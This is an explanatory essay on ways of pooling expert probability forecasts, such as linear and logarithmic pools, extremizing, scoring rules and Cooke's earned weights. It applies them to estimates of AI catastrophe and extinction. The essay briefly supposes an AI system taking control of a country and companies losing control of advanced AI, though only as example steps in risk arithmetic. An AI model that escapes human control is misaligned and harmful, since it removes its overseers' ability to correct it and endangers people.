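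Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, therefore define the geometric pool only relative to a stated partition, a list of exclusive outcomes covering every possibility. Anyone who reports a geometric pool for AI catastrophe should state the list, because the five-outcome survey question and a yes-or-no question could yield different pooled risks even if every respondent answered both consistently.

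Mennen treats this dependence as a reason to reject the rule. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, three experts consider outcomes A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. The first expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, the second 25%, 50% and 25%, and the third 25%, 25% and 50%. Pooling the odds of each outcome separately gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. One reply is to rescale each figure to a third, as the logarithmic pool does when it handles all three outcomes together. Mennen objects that the probability of A then depends on whether anyone asked about B and C. This is odd, because asking about B and C provides no information about A.

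The linear pool avoids this problem. It puts catastrophe at 30.5% however the organiser divides the outcomes, because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List call this eventwise independence. They cite a theorem by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and preserve unanimous opinions.

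Dietrich and List question whether eventwise independence is always desirable. Nobody has a direct opinion on an artificial event such as "snow or wind", so it is unclear why a group's probability for it should depend only on the members' probabilities for the combination. The linear pool can also create correlations. If one expert gives each of two unrelated events 10% and another gives each of them 90%, an equally weighted pool gives each event 50%. But it gives a 41% probability to both happening, the average of the experts' 1% and 81%, whereas the probability would be 25% if the events were independent. Other standard pools can also create correlations, though this may not be a fault.

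### When new evidence arrives

Suppose the optimist and pessimist both learn something that they agree is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each doubles their odds, so the optimist moves from 1% to about 2% and the pessimist from 60% to 75%. The linear pool of these new figures is 38.5%, but doubling the odds of the original linear pool of 30.5% gives 46.7%. The logarithmic pool rises from 11.0% to 19.8% whether the experts update before or after pooling.

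The name for this property is external Bayesianity. Without it, a person who controls when the evidence comes out can influence the group's conclusion.

Defenders of the linear pool reasonably reply that the evidence should also change each expert's weight. The pessimist thought such evidence more likely to appear. If the experts start with equal weights and gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted it, the optimist's weight falls to 38.7% and the pessimist's rises to 61.3%. The weighted average of 2% and 75% is then 46.7%, the same as pooling first and then updating. The linear pool fails the test only if its weights stay fixed, and it is strange to keep them fixed if one thinks that one of the two experts has the right model.

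Dietrich and List find external Bayesianity compelling only when all the experts have the same information and differ in how they interpret it. If each expert has private information, they favour multiplying the probabilities and rescaling the results, without taking a root. Applied to the optimist and pessimist, with equal starting probabilities for the five outcomes, this multiplicative pool gives catastrophe a probability of 6.9%. Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be defended as a fair procedure for a group, but not as the best use of the group's evidence.

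### Why extremize?

Neyman explains extremizing with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. The right combined probability is 2/3 if they watched the same toss, but 3/4 if they watched different tosses, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Any average of the two forecasts gives 2/3 in both cases.

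How far to extremize therefore depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, it is correct to add up their updates, which means extremizing the logarithmic pool by a factor equal to the number of experts. Real experts share much of their evidence, so the factor should be far smaller.

The direction depends on where the experts started. A more general formula moves the pool away from a base rate instead of 50%:

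new log-odds = base log-odds + d × (pooled log-odds − base log-odds).

With d = 1.5, extremizing the 11.0% chance of catastrophe away from 50% lowers it to 4.1%, but extremizing it away from a base rate of 1% raises it to about 30%. The adjustment is no better than the choice of base rate on this question, and the experts also disagree about the base rate.

### Matching the pool to the score

Proper scoring rules differ in the errors they penalise most. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% therefore scores much worse than one of 1% under the logarithmic rule, while forecasts of 40% and 41% score almost the same.

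*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that each proper scoring rule has a matching method of pooling forecasts. The Brier score matches linear pooling, and the logarithmic score matches logarithmic pooling.

As an example of matching, suppose someone who knows nothing about AI will be scored on her forecast of whether a catastrophe happens. She could toss a coin to decide whether to copy the optimist's 1% or the pessimist's 60%. Under the Brier score, her average penalty would be 0.570 if the catastrophe happens and 0.180 if it doesn't. Reporting 30.5% would lower these penalties to 0.483 and 0.093, a reduction of 0.087 in both cases. No other report guarantees as large a reduction. Under the logarithmic score, the report with the largest guaranteed reduction is 11.0%, which lowers the average penalty by 0.347 whatever happens.

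Neyman and Roughgarden see the choice of score as a judgement about which differences between probabilities matter. A hurricane forecaster cares whether the risk is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, because each calls for a different response. If a well-informed model gives 0.1% and a poorly informed one gives 20%, the linear pool gives about 10% and the logarithmic pool 1.6%. A campaign consultant looking for close races has little reason to care whether a hopeless candidate's chance is 0.1% or 1%, so linear pooling may suit her better.

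This reasoning seems to favour the logarithmic pool for existential risk, where small probabilities matter a great deal, but the logarithmic score can also support the linear pool. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, credits Pettigrew (2019) as well as Neyman and Roughgarden with the result for the Brier score, and extends it to a large family of scores. The logarithmic score is outside that family because its measure of distance between two forecasts is asymmetric, meaning that it depends on which forecast is treated as true. If the pooled forecast is treated as true, the logarithmic pool minimises the experts' average loss from reporting their own forecasts, whereas if each expert in turn is treated as right, the linear pool minimises the pool's average loss. So even under the logarithmic score, someone who thinks one of the experts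 is right but doesn't know which should average the probabilities.

### Averaging odds or averaging probabilities

People who use the geometric mean of odds by default mainly argue that it handles new evidence consistently, gives real weight to very low forecasts, and has done better in tests. Some of them make an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Suppose a researcher estimates the chance of advanced AI by 2040 twice, first assuming that present methods are enough and then assuming that they aren't. By the laws of probability, she must weight each estimate by the probability of its assumption and add the results, which is a linear pool.

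Mennen thinks the exception is much broader. Averaging the probabilities is correct if one expert is well calibrated and has considered all the evidence, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which expert is which.

Mennen also denies that a very low probability always reflects strong evidence. For example, one expert might give every sequence of the next 20 coin tosses the same chance, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert is making the remarkable claim, and presumably has some reason for it. Whether the AI optimist or the AI pessimist is making the more remarkable claim again depends on the prior. The pessimist's 60% needs explaining to someone who starts at 1%, but someone who starts at 50% would need an explanation for the optimist's 1%.

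Critics of Mennen's essay responded with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool is 1%, which would make tickets worth buying, while the logarithmic pool is about 1 in 20 million. But the same ten numbers could come from people estimating the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them calculate how rare a random sequence of that length would be, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of a common virus. In this case the high forecast should get most of the weight, but a rule that uses only the numbers would give the same answer as it did for the lottery.

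A further argument for averaging probabilities comes from expected value. Suppose a person can choose between a sure payoff of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if some event happens. One expert gives the event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities (the linear pool) gives 5.05%, so the gamble is worth 25.25 and she should take it. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, so the gamble is worth about 5 and she should refuse it.

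The gap widens if the second expert becomes more extreme. If the forecasts are 10% and one in a billion, using the geometric mean of odds makes the gamble worth less than the sure 10 even for a prize of 500,000, although the first expert values it at 50,000. If there is an even chance that the first expert is right, refusing the gamble looks like a serious mistake. A well-calibrated forecaster would need overwhelming evidence to say one in a billion, but scientific models often produce such numbers through calculations that leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong.

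A second case appears to count against the linear pool. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is 505 years. Using the linear pool of 5.05% for every year gives only about 20 years, and using the logarithmic pool gives about 96.

The 5.05% probability is still right for the first year, but using it unchanged in later years is a mistake, because each year the institution survives is evidence for the expert who gave 0.1%. It is safer to work out the consequences under each expert's view and average them at the end. In the gamble, this gives the same answer as the linear pool because the gamble's value is proportional to the probability.

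The linear pool is probably the better way to combine the optimist's and pessimist's probabilities, because they seem to disagree more over which model is right than because they hold separate pieces of evidence. The lack of convergence in the 2022 tournament fits this reading. The case for the linear pool is weaker for AI researchers in general. Most of them give some probability to both extremes, so many may already have averaged over rival models themselves.

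### What the accuracy tests found

Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the mean or median probability, and extremizing it (moving it closer to 0 or 1) improved the score further. But they chose the best extremizing factor after seeing the results, which overstates the benefit of extremizing.

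Seaver (1978) found little difference between the two averages in an experiment with 11 groups of four people and 100 trivia questions. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two averages give similar answers.

The largest of these comparisons used 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Lower scores are better. All the pools in the table give more weight to recent predictions.

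| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremized | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from the 36% base rate | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Always forecasting 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

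The geometric mean of odds beats the mean of probabilities, but most of its lead disappears once both are extremized. This suggests that it did well largely because it gives more extreme answers and the crowd was underconfident. Krüger proves that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts, such as their mean, is underconfident by an amount that depends on how much the forecasts disagree.

These results also benefit from hindsight, since the analyst picked the extremizing factors and the 36% base rate using the same questions used to test them. On a slightly smaller set of questions, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 gave a worse logarithmic score than not extremizing. By one measure, the community's underconfidence fell from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards. When the analysts set the factor using only the previous 100 questions, the extremized and plain versions performed almost identically over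 the most recent 200 or so questions.

The pooling rule also mattered less than the weights. Giving recent predictions more weight improved the Brier score of the mean of probabilities by 0.016, while switching from that mean to the geometric mean of odds improved the score by 0.006.

It is doubtful that any of this carries over to AI catastrophe. The first Metaculus comparison used a scale from 1% to 99%, which excludes forecasts like one in a million, where the rules differ most. Its questions also have a base rate, and its forecasters have a record that can be used to estimate how underconfident they are. Nobody knows whether people who forecast the fate of humanity are underconfident or overconfident. If they are overconfident, the more cautious linear pool could well be more accurate.

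The outcome would tell us little about which forecast was better. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome will have been only 1.3 times as likely under a forecast of 11.0% as under one of 30.5%. If one does happen, it will have been 2.8 times as likely under the higher forecast, but there may be no one left to compare the two. The tests are a fair reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds, perhaps lightly extremized, for a crowd answering short-range questions, but they are weak evidence about how to pool two opposed views of a single unprecedented event.

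### Treating each forecast as evidence

A Bayesian doesn't average the experts at all. She starts with her own prior and treats the forecasts p₁ to pₙ as observations, much like readings from instruments:

new odds of E = prior odds of E × P(p₁, …, pₙ if E) / P(p₁, …, pₙ if not E).

The fraction measures how much more likely the experts would be to give these forecasts if the event were going to happen than if it weren't.

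The same forecasts can justify very different conclusions. Mennen considers two experts who both say 25%. If they started at 50% and found independent evidence, each has evidence of 3 to 1 against the event. Together that makes 9 to 1 against, so the combined probability is 10%. If they started at 10% and found independent evidence, each has evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the combined probability is 50%. If they saw the same evidence, the combined probability is 25% from either starting point.

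The correct combined probability can lie far outside the range of the experts' forecasts. Suppose a dealer gives Ann, Ben and Cara one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. Ann and Ben each look only at their own card and give Cara a 50% chance of winning. Either would have said 0% if they held the king, so Cara must have it, and her chance of winning is 100%.

For most panels, the hard part is modelling how the experts' information overlaps. Neyman describes a framework in which a quantity is the sum of independent pieces and each expert sees some of them. Suppose there are three pieces, each with mean zero and the same variance. The first expert sees pieces one and two, and the second sees pieces two and three. Adding their forecasts would count piece two twice, while averaging them would give pieces one and three only half their proper weight. The linear combination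 with the lowest expected squared error is the average multiplied by 4/3. With no overlap the multiplier would be 2, and with complete overlap it would be 1. Extremizing is a rough way to make this correction without knowing which expert saw which pieces.

Correlated errors also limit the benefit of a large panel. If 100 equally accurate experts make errors with a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them, their average forecast is only about as accurate as the average of two such experts with independent errors. AI researchers who read the same papers and argue with the same colleagues may well make errors this strongly correlated, though nobody can measure the correlation for an event that has never happened.

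An expert's forecast may also reflect temperament. If the pessimist would have said 60% however safe AI was, hearing 60% should not change anyone's mind. The same applies to an optimist who would always have said 1%. A Bayesian who suspected this of both would ignore their figures and either stay near her prior or ask for their arguments and judge those.

Pettigrew and Weisberg accept Bayes' rule as the standard answer but note that it requires prior probabilities for what other people will believe, which most of us have never formed. Neyman and Roughgarden add that the full calculation is computationally intractable in general, because it must account for every dependence between the experts.

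Simple pools can therefore serve as approximations, and which one works depends on what the experts are reporting. In an example by Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people start with the same open mind about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in another 100. Someone who saw all 200 tosses would conclude that the coin is probably close to fair. The linear pool of their opinions about the bias has peaks near 70% and 30%, with a dip between them where the right answer lies. The geometric pool has a single peak in the right place, at 50%, but it exactly matches the opinion of someone who saw 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it reflects only half as much evidence as the two people have between them.

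The coin has a single bias, and both people have sampled it fairly, so their disagreement is due to luck and more tosses would remove it. If they had held rival theories about a coin that nobody could toss, the two peaks would have accurately described what they knew.

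## Whose forecasts should count for more?

Every pool so far has weighted the experts equally. Because the optimist and the pessimist are so far apart, other weights would change the result a great deal. Giving the pessimist three times the optimist's weight produces a linear pool of 45% for catastrophe, and reversing those weights produces 16%. Someone could defend either choice by citing the experts' credentials, but a record of who has been right would be a better defence.

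### Earning weights on test questions

The classical model turns such a record into weights. The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed it in 1988, and analysts have since used it with more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear safety and food poisoning.

Colson and Cooke (2018) describe the procedure in *Expert Elicitation*. An analyst writes two sets of questions. The target questions need expert judgement because no data can answer them. The calibration questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers or soon will, and the experts can't look them up. Quiz questions, such as the population of Venice, are no use because experts do no better on them than anyone else, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

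For each question, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, and so claims a 90% chance that the truth lies between the outer two. On ten calibration questions, an expert should therefore expect about one miss. Even if the expert's ranges are sound, bad luck will produce three or more misses 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The expert's statistical accuracy score is a probability of this kind, from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The full version also depends on how the true values fall around the medians, so an expert who always guesses too low gets a lower score.

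An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so a second score measures informativeness. For example, an estimate that 5% to 10% of a population has been exposed to a hazard is much more informative than an estimate of 3% to 90%. The analyst gives zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff and weights the rest in proportion to the product of their two scores. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the weighted panel its best score on the calibration questions. The final forecast is a linear pool with these weights.

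In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about things like the annual fish catch. Seven received no weight. The other two had statistical accuracy scores of 0.45 and 0.10, but their weights were closer together, at 65% and 35%, because the second expert gave narrower ranges. The expert with the narrowest ranges had the worst statistical accuracy score, about one in a billion. Weighting all nine experts equally hardly changed the median estimates of the damage, but it made the 90% ranges 34% wider on average.

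The nine were not an unusually weak panel. Colson and Cooke examined 320 experts, all established in their fields, across 33 studies. Only 87 had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. A review of six panels found that peer ratings, though easier to obtain, correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance. Weights based on citations also performed poorly. These results are a reason to doubt that an AI forecast deserves extra weight because a famous scientist made it.

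### Do earned weights beat equal weights?

The weighted panel nearly always scores better than an equally weighted panel on the calibration questions, but this is weak evidence because the analyst used the same questions to set the weights. Scoring both panels on the target questions would be a stronger test, but nobody had observed the answers in any of the 33 studies.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using experts' performance on 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The earned weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without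 uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and the earned weights did better in 42.

The earned weights won these comparisons on the product of the two scores. On statistical accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better on the questions held back, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5, so both are respectable. The earned weights won because they gave much narrower ranges and were only a little less accurate. They are therefore less attractive than 42 wins out of 49 would imply for someone who mainly fears being overconfident, as one might about human extinction.

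The weights also explain only a small part of the improvement in single-figure predictions. Cooke and colleagues used the plain average of the experts' medians as a benchmark. Its typical error was 1.65 times that of the weighted panel and 1.46 times that of a panel that pooled the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for distributions, and switching from equal to earned weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%.

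Earlier tests gave weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the panel on the missing question. Earned weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng ran similar tests and found a clear advantage across 28 studies but no significant difference across 40.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against earned weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the experts are weighted in proportion to how well they predicted the tosses, their weights are equal and the panel's forecast is 50%. Now leave out one of the tails. The first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the panel gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of being tails. Leaving out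 a head causes the same error in the other direction.

The bias is real, and it arises because a single question can greatly change the weights. That sensitivity is also a weakness in the method, because a weight that depends so much on one answer is an unreliable measure of skill. Colson and Cooke note that dropping one question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more.

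Some skill seems to persist, at least within a panel. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members. If experts differed only by luck, the best member of a shuffled panel would look about as good as the best member of the real one. The differences between experts in the real panels were far bigger than shuffling could produce.

Research on economic and business forecasts tends to favour equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews fifty years of this research and finds that simple averages are hard to beat, even with schemes that should do better in theory. This is known as the forecast combination puzzle. It arises partly because an analyst has to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates can reduce accuracy by more than good weights would improve it. These findings may be compatible with the 33 studies, in which the best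 expert's statistical accuracy was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. With gaps that wide, even rough weights can help. Equal weights are safer where forecasters differ little in skill, or where there are few questions to judge them by.

### Is there any record for the end of the century?

Calibration questions have to resemble the question being forecast. Colson and Cooke relay the view that the ideal subject for expert judgement is a quantity such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. Nobody can measure it in practice, but scientists have measured closely related quantities. The behaviour of a god is at the other extreme, because no field has relevant measurements. AI catastrophe falls between these. Researchers can measure what AI systems do, but the outcome also depends on how companies and governments behave, and there may be no experts at predicting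 outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour.

Low probabilities make the problem worse. The tournament's medians for extinction from AI were 3% and 0.38%. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 3% chance and another gives each a 0.38% chance. If the first is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one disaster will happen. If the second is right, the chance is still 32%. Even 100 forecasts each might not show which forecaster was better, and humanity can go extinct only once. Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" as a test of such a forecast.

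Harford describes one attempt to address this problem. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, has AI systems forecast losses from AI of increasing size, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses happen often enough to build a track record. That record is useful for judging forecasts of the largest losses only if large losses would have the same causes as small ones. A forecaster might be excellent at predicting fraud and software failures but have no idea whether an AI system could take control of a country.

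The closest thing to a track record for people is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts remained far apart on the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is well within chance. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so pooling helped far more than picking the right group would have.

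Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
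| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results came about largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as a single surprise, with the typical ratio of the four, they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1.

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change in general, which made them more accurate than the experts here but less accurate on the other subject.

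The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk, none of them statistically significant. This is not strong evidence that skill and risk views are unrelated, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which would hide a modest correlation. Many of the questions were also about unlikely events that did not happen or slow trends that continued. Two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues", did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

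For now, the tournament gives little reason to move far from equal weights between the superforecasters and the AI experts. The experts have earned slightly more weight on AI progress, but predicting progress well is a different skill from predicting whether it will be dangerous. Averaging the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 (0.38%) with the experts' (3%) gives 1.7% with equal weights and 2.3% if the experts get three times the weight. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

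### Ten more people with the same view

Without a good track record to go on, counting heads is a poor way to weight forecasts, because colleagues who share sources can add hardly any new information. Suppose ten colleagues of the pessimist join the panel. They have read the same papers, eat lunch together, and give catastrophe probabilities between 55% and 65%, with an average of 60%. The equal-weight pool rises from 30.5% to 55.1%. If ten colleagues of the optimist had joined instead, all with figures near 1%, it would have fallen to 5.9%. The median would move even further, to about 60% in the first case or about 1% in the second.

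How much the newcomers should count depends on how closely their errors go together. If n equally accurate people make errors with a correlation of r between any two of them, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

people with independent errors. Eleven people with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 independent ones. The table gives each cluster of eleven a weight equal to this number and the lone dissenter a weight of 1, on the assumption that the dissenter's errors are independent of the cluster's.

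| Correlation within the cluster | Ten colleagues join the pessimist | Ten colleagues join the optimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.1% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 39.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.9 | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| 1 | 30.5% | 30.5% |

The top row shows the head count. Most of the effect is gone once the correlation reaches 0.9. Wang and colleagues make the same point about statistical forecasts, which usually draw on overlapping data and similar methods, so averaging them brings little benefit.

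Earned weights don't solve this problem. In the classical model, ten copies of a good expert would each get the same score as the original and would together get ten times the weight. An organiser has to correct for this separately, for example by giving each school of thought a fixed share of the weight, and then somebody has to decide what counts as a school. People who have all studied the same good evidence ought to agree, so agreement within a group isn't a sign of error, but it adds less information than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would.

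Talking Points Memo, an American political site, describes the AI company employees who swap extinction estimates as a "very, very strange niche community". The description is unkind, but members of a small community can influence each other's estimates, which is a reason to count them as fewer independent forecasts than there are forecasters. The same applies to a circle of sceptics who quote each other.

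### Who chooses to study the risk?

People who worry about a danger are more likely to make it their career, and this alone can raise a field's average estimate of the danger. If 100 of 1,000 capable people who have not yet chosen what to work on give AI catastrophe a 40% chance, and the other 900 give it 2%, their average is 5.8%. If half of the worried people then take up the subject, but only one in twenty of the rest do, the field will have 50 worried members and 45 unworried ones. Its average will be 22%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

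There is some sign of this in the tournament, where the general existential-risk experts gave a higher median probability of AI extinction than any other group. But the same pattern would appear if people studied the subject and found good reason to worry. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations, because that requires knowing what people thought before they entered the field.

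Organisers can also select for disagreement. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Choosing people with such different views helps to find out what the disagreement is about. But because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the two forecasts, a factor of more than 160, would be a poor guide to how far experts and superforecasters differ in general.

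Other pressures push estimates of risk down. People who think advanced AI would be a disaster may avoid jobs that involve building it, which would leave AI researchers as a group more hopeful than equally informed outsiders. Those who stay have careers, and sometimes shares, that depend on the technology being a good thing. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that some executives may also overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers protect them. She thinks dire forecasts may partly be a marketing strategy for some people, so financial interest can push estimates in either direction.

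These effects are hard to correct for because nobody has measured them. A reader who discounts only the worriers' forecasts because of selection, or only the industry's because of its interests, will probably end up close to their original view. A sounder approach gives less weight to the average of any self-selected group and more to reasons that would persuade someone who had not chosen to join it.

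### The outsider's problem

In September 2026 Hanania took up the economist Scott Sumner's question of how an outsider should assess the risk. He starts from the premise that a non-expert can probably trust an expert consensus. Experts have no consensus on AI, so he asks what a non-expert should do with the numbers.

An outsider can learn from experts' forecasts without choosing one authority to follow. AI researchers disagree about how likely each extreme is, but most don't rule out either, so an outsider who is nearly certain of one is claiming to know more than most of the people who study AI.

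Before she spends long deciding which experts to trust, she can check how much the choice changes her estimate. If she can't tell which of the tournament's two groups deserves more trust, she can try weights ranging from 3 to 1 in favour of one group to 3 to 1 in favour of the other. The pooled chance of extinction by 2100 stays between about 1.0% and 2.3%, so she can more or less stop worrying about the weights. For the invented optimist and pessimist, the same range of weights gives estimates from 16% to 45%.

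Whichever experts she picks, she needs to know what they assumed about policy. A commenter on Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasts already allow for governments banning or restricting the technology. If so, citing those forecasts as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake. Two experts who agree on how dangerous unregulated AI would be could still give very different probabilities of catastrophe because one has more faith in legislators.

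### Are the numbers empty?

Several writers think the outsider should disregard the figures. They were responding to a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that a chance of rain is based on physics and long records, while no data exist on extinction by AI, and that pooling baseless forecasts only produces another baseless number. Her article also shows how carelessly people handle these figures, because it quotes Hubinger's ten-year forecast and then gives the deadline as 2030.

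Véliz argues that we can learn little about the world from predictions that vary so widely. They are "all over the place because we are clueless", she told The Irish Times. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Talking Points Memo discusses, makes the narrower complaint that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. The site's own writer goes further and says that nobody has a framework for assigning these probabilities.

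The most careful version is AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They approve of quantitative forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, the expert panel described earlier. They object that people are used to probabilities that come from tested methods, so people give the same authority to a probability that is only a guess. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would rightly ask for the evidence. A government has a further duty to explain itself, because it should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

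The usual reply is that people who refuse to name a probability still act as if they had one, and that leaving it unstated only makes it harder to criticise. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 billion dollars and would certainly prevent a possible loss of 50 billion. A government that considers only expected costs is acting as if the chance of the loss is above 2% if it adopts the rule, and below 2% if it rejects it.

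This point is correct but limited, and the critics' own example supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That sensible policy relies on a very low probability that no tested model has produced, so the lack of a tested model can't by itself justify treating a risk as negligible. Some of the critics also make forecasts of their own. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a more pessimistic group, and Marcus thinks the timing in one recent warning is exaggerated. Neither judgement would make sense if every forecast were equally uninformative.

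But the government's choice shows only whether its estimate is above or below 2%, and only if the costs are right, the rule works and nothing else influenced the decision. The reply doesn't show that Hubinger's 10% is better than anyone else's figure, or that the difference between 5% and 10% in a survey means much. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton seems to hold both positions. Harford quotes him as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

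A forecaster can meet part of the objection by showing how she reached her number. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges readers to examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the figures. Suppose a forecaster explains that she got 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that companies build AI far more capable than people, a 40% chance that they then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that it could go on to kill everyone. AI researchers can judge the first two steps. The third depends partly on biology, weapons and infrastructure, where Marcus says the insiders know least. If specialists in those fields persuade her to lower the third figure from 50% to 5%, her total falls from 10% to 1%, and she can accept their advice on that step without deferring to them on the others.

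## What happens to two peaks when whole forecasts are averaged?

An expert can forecast a quantity by giving a curve that shows how likely each value is, instead of a few probabilities. For example, an economist might think growth over the next twenty years could be anywhere from −5% to 30% a year, with some rates far more likely than others. When two experts' curves peak at different values, one common way of averaging them keeps both peaks, while the other can merge them into a single peak at a value that neither expert thought likely.

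### Averaging probabilities and averaging percentiles

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities at each value. It is the rule that gave the invented optimist and pessimist a 30.5% chance of catastrophe, applied at every point on the scale. Quantile averaging averages the experts' values at each percentile, so the new median is the average of their medians and the new 5th percentile is the average of their 5th percentiles. For n experts,

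linear pool: F(x) = [F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n

quantile average: Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

where F₁(x) is the first expert's probability that the quantity is at or below x, and Q₁(p) is the value that has a share p of that expert's probability at or below it.

Suppose two experts each forecast a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, one with a mean of −2 and the other with a mean of 2.

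| | First expert | Second expert | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5th percentile | −3.64 | 0.36 | −3.28 | −1.64 |
| 95th percentile | −0.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 | 1.64 |
| Chance of a value below −2 | 50% | 0.003% | 25% | 2.3% |
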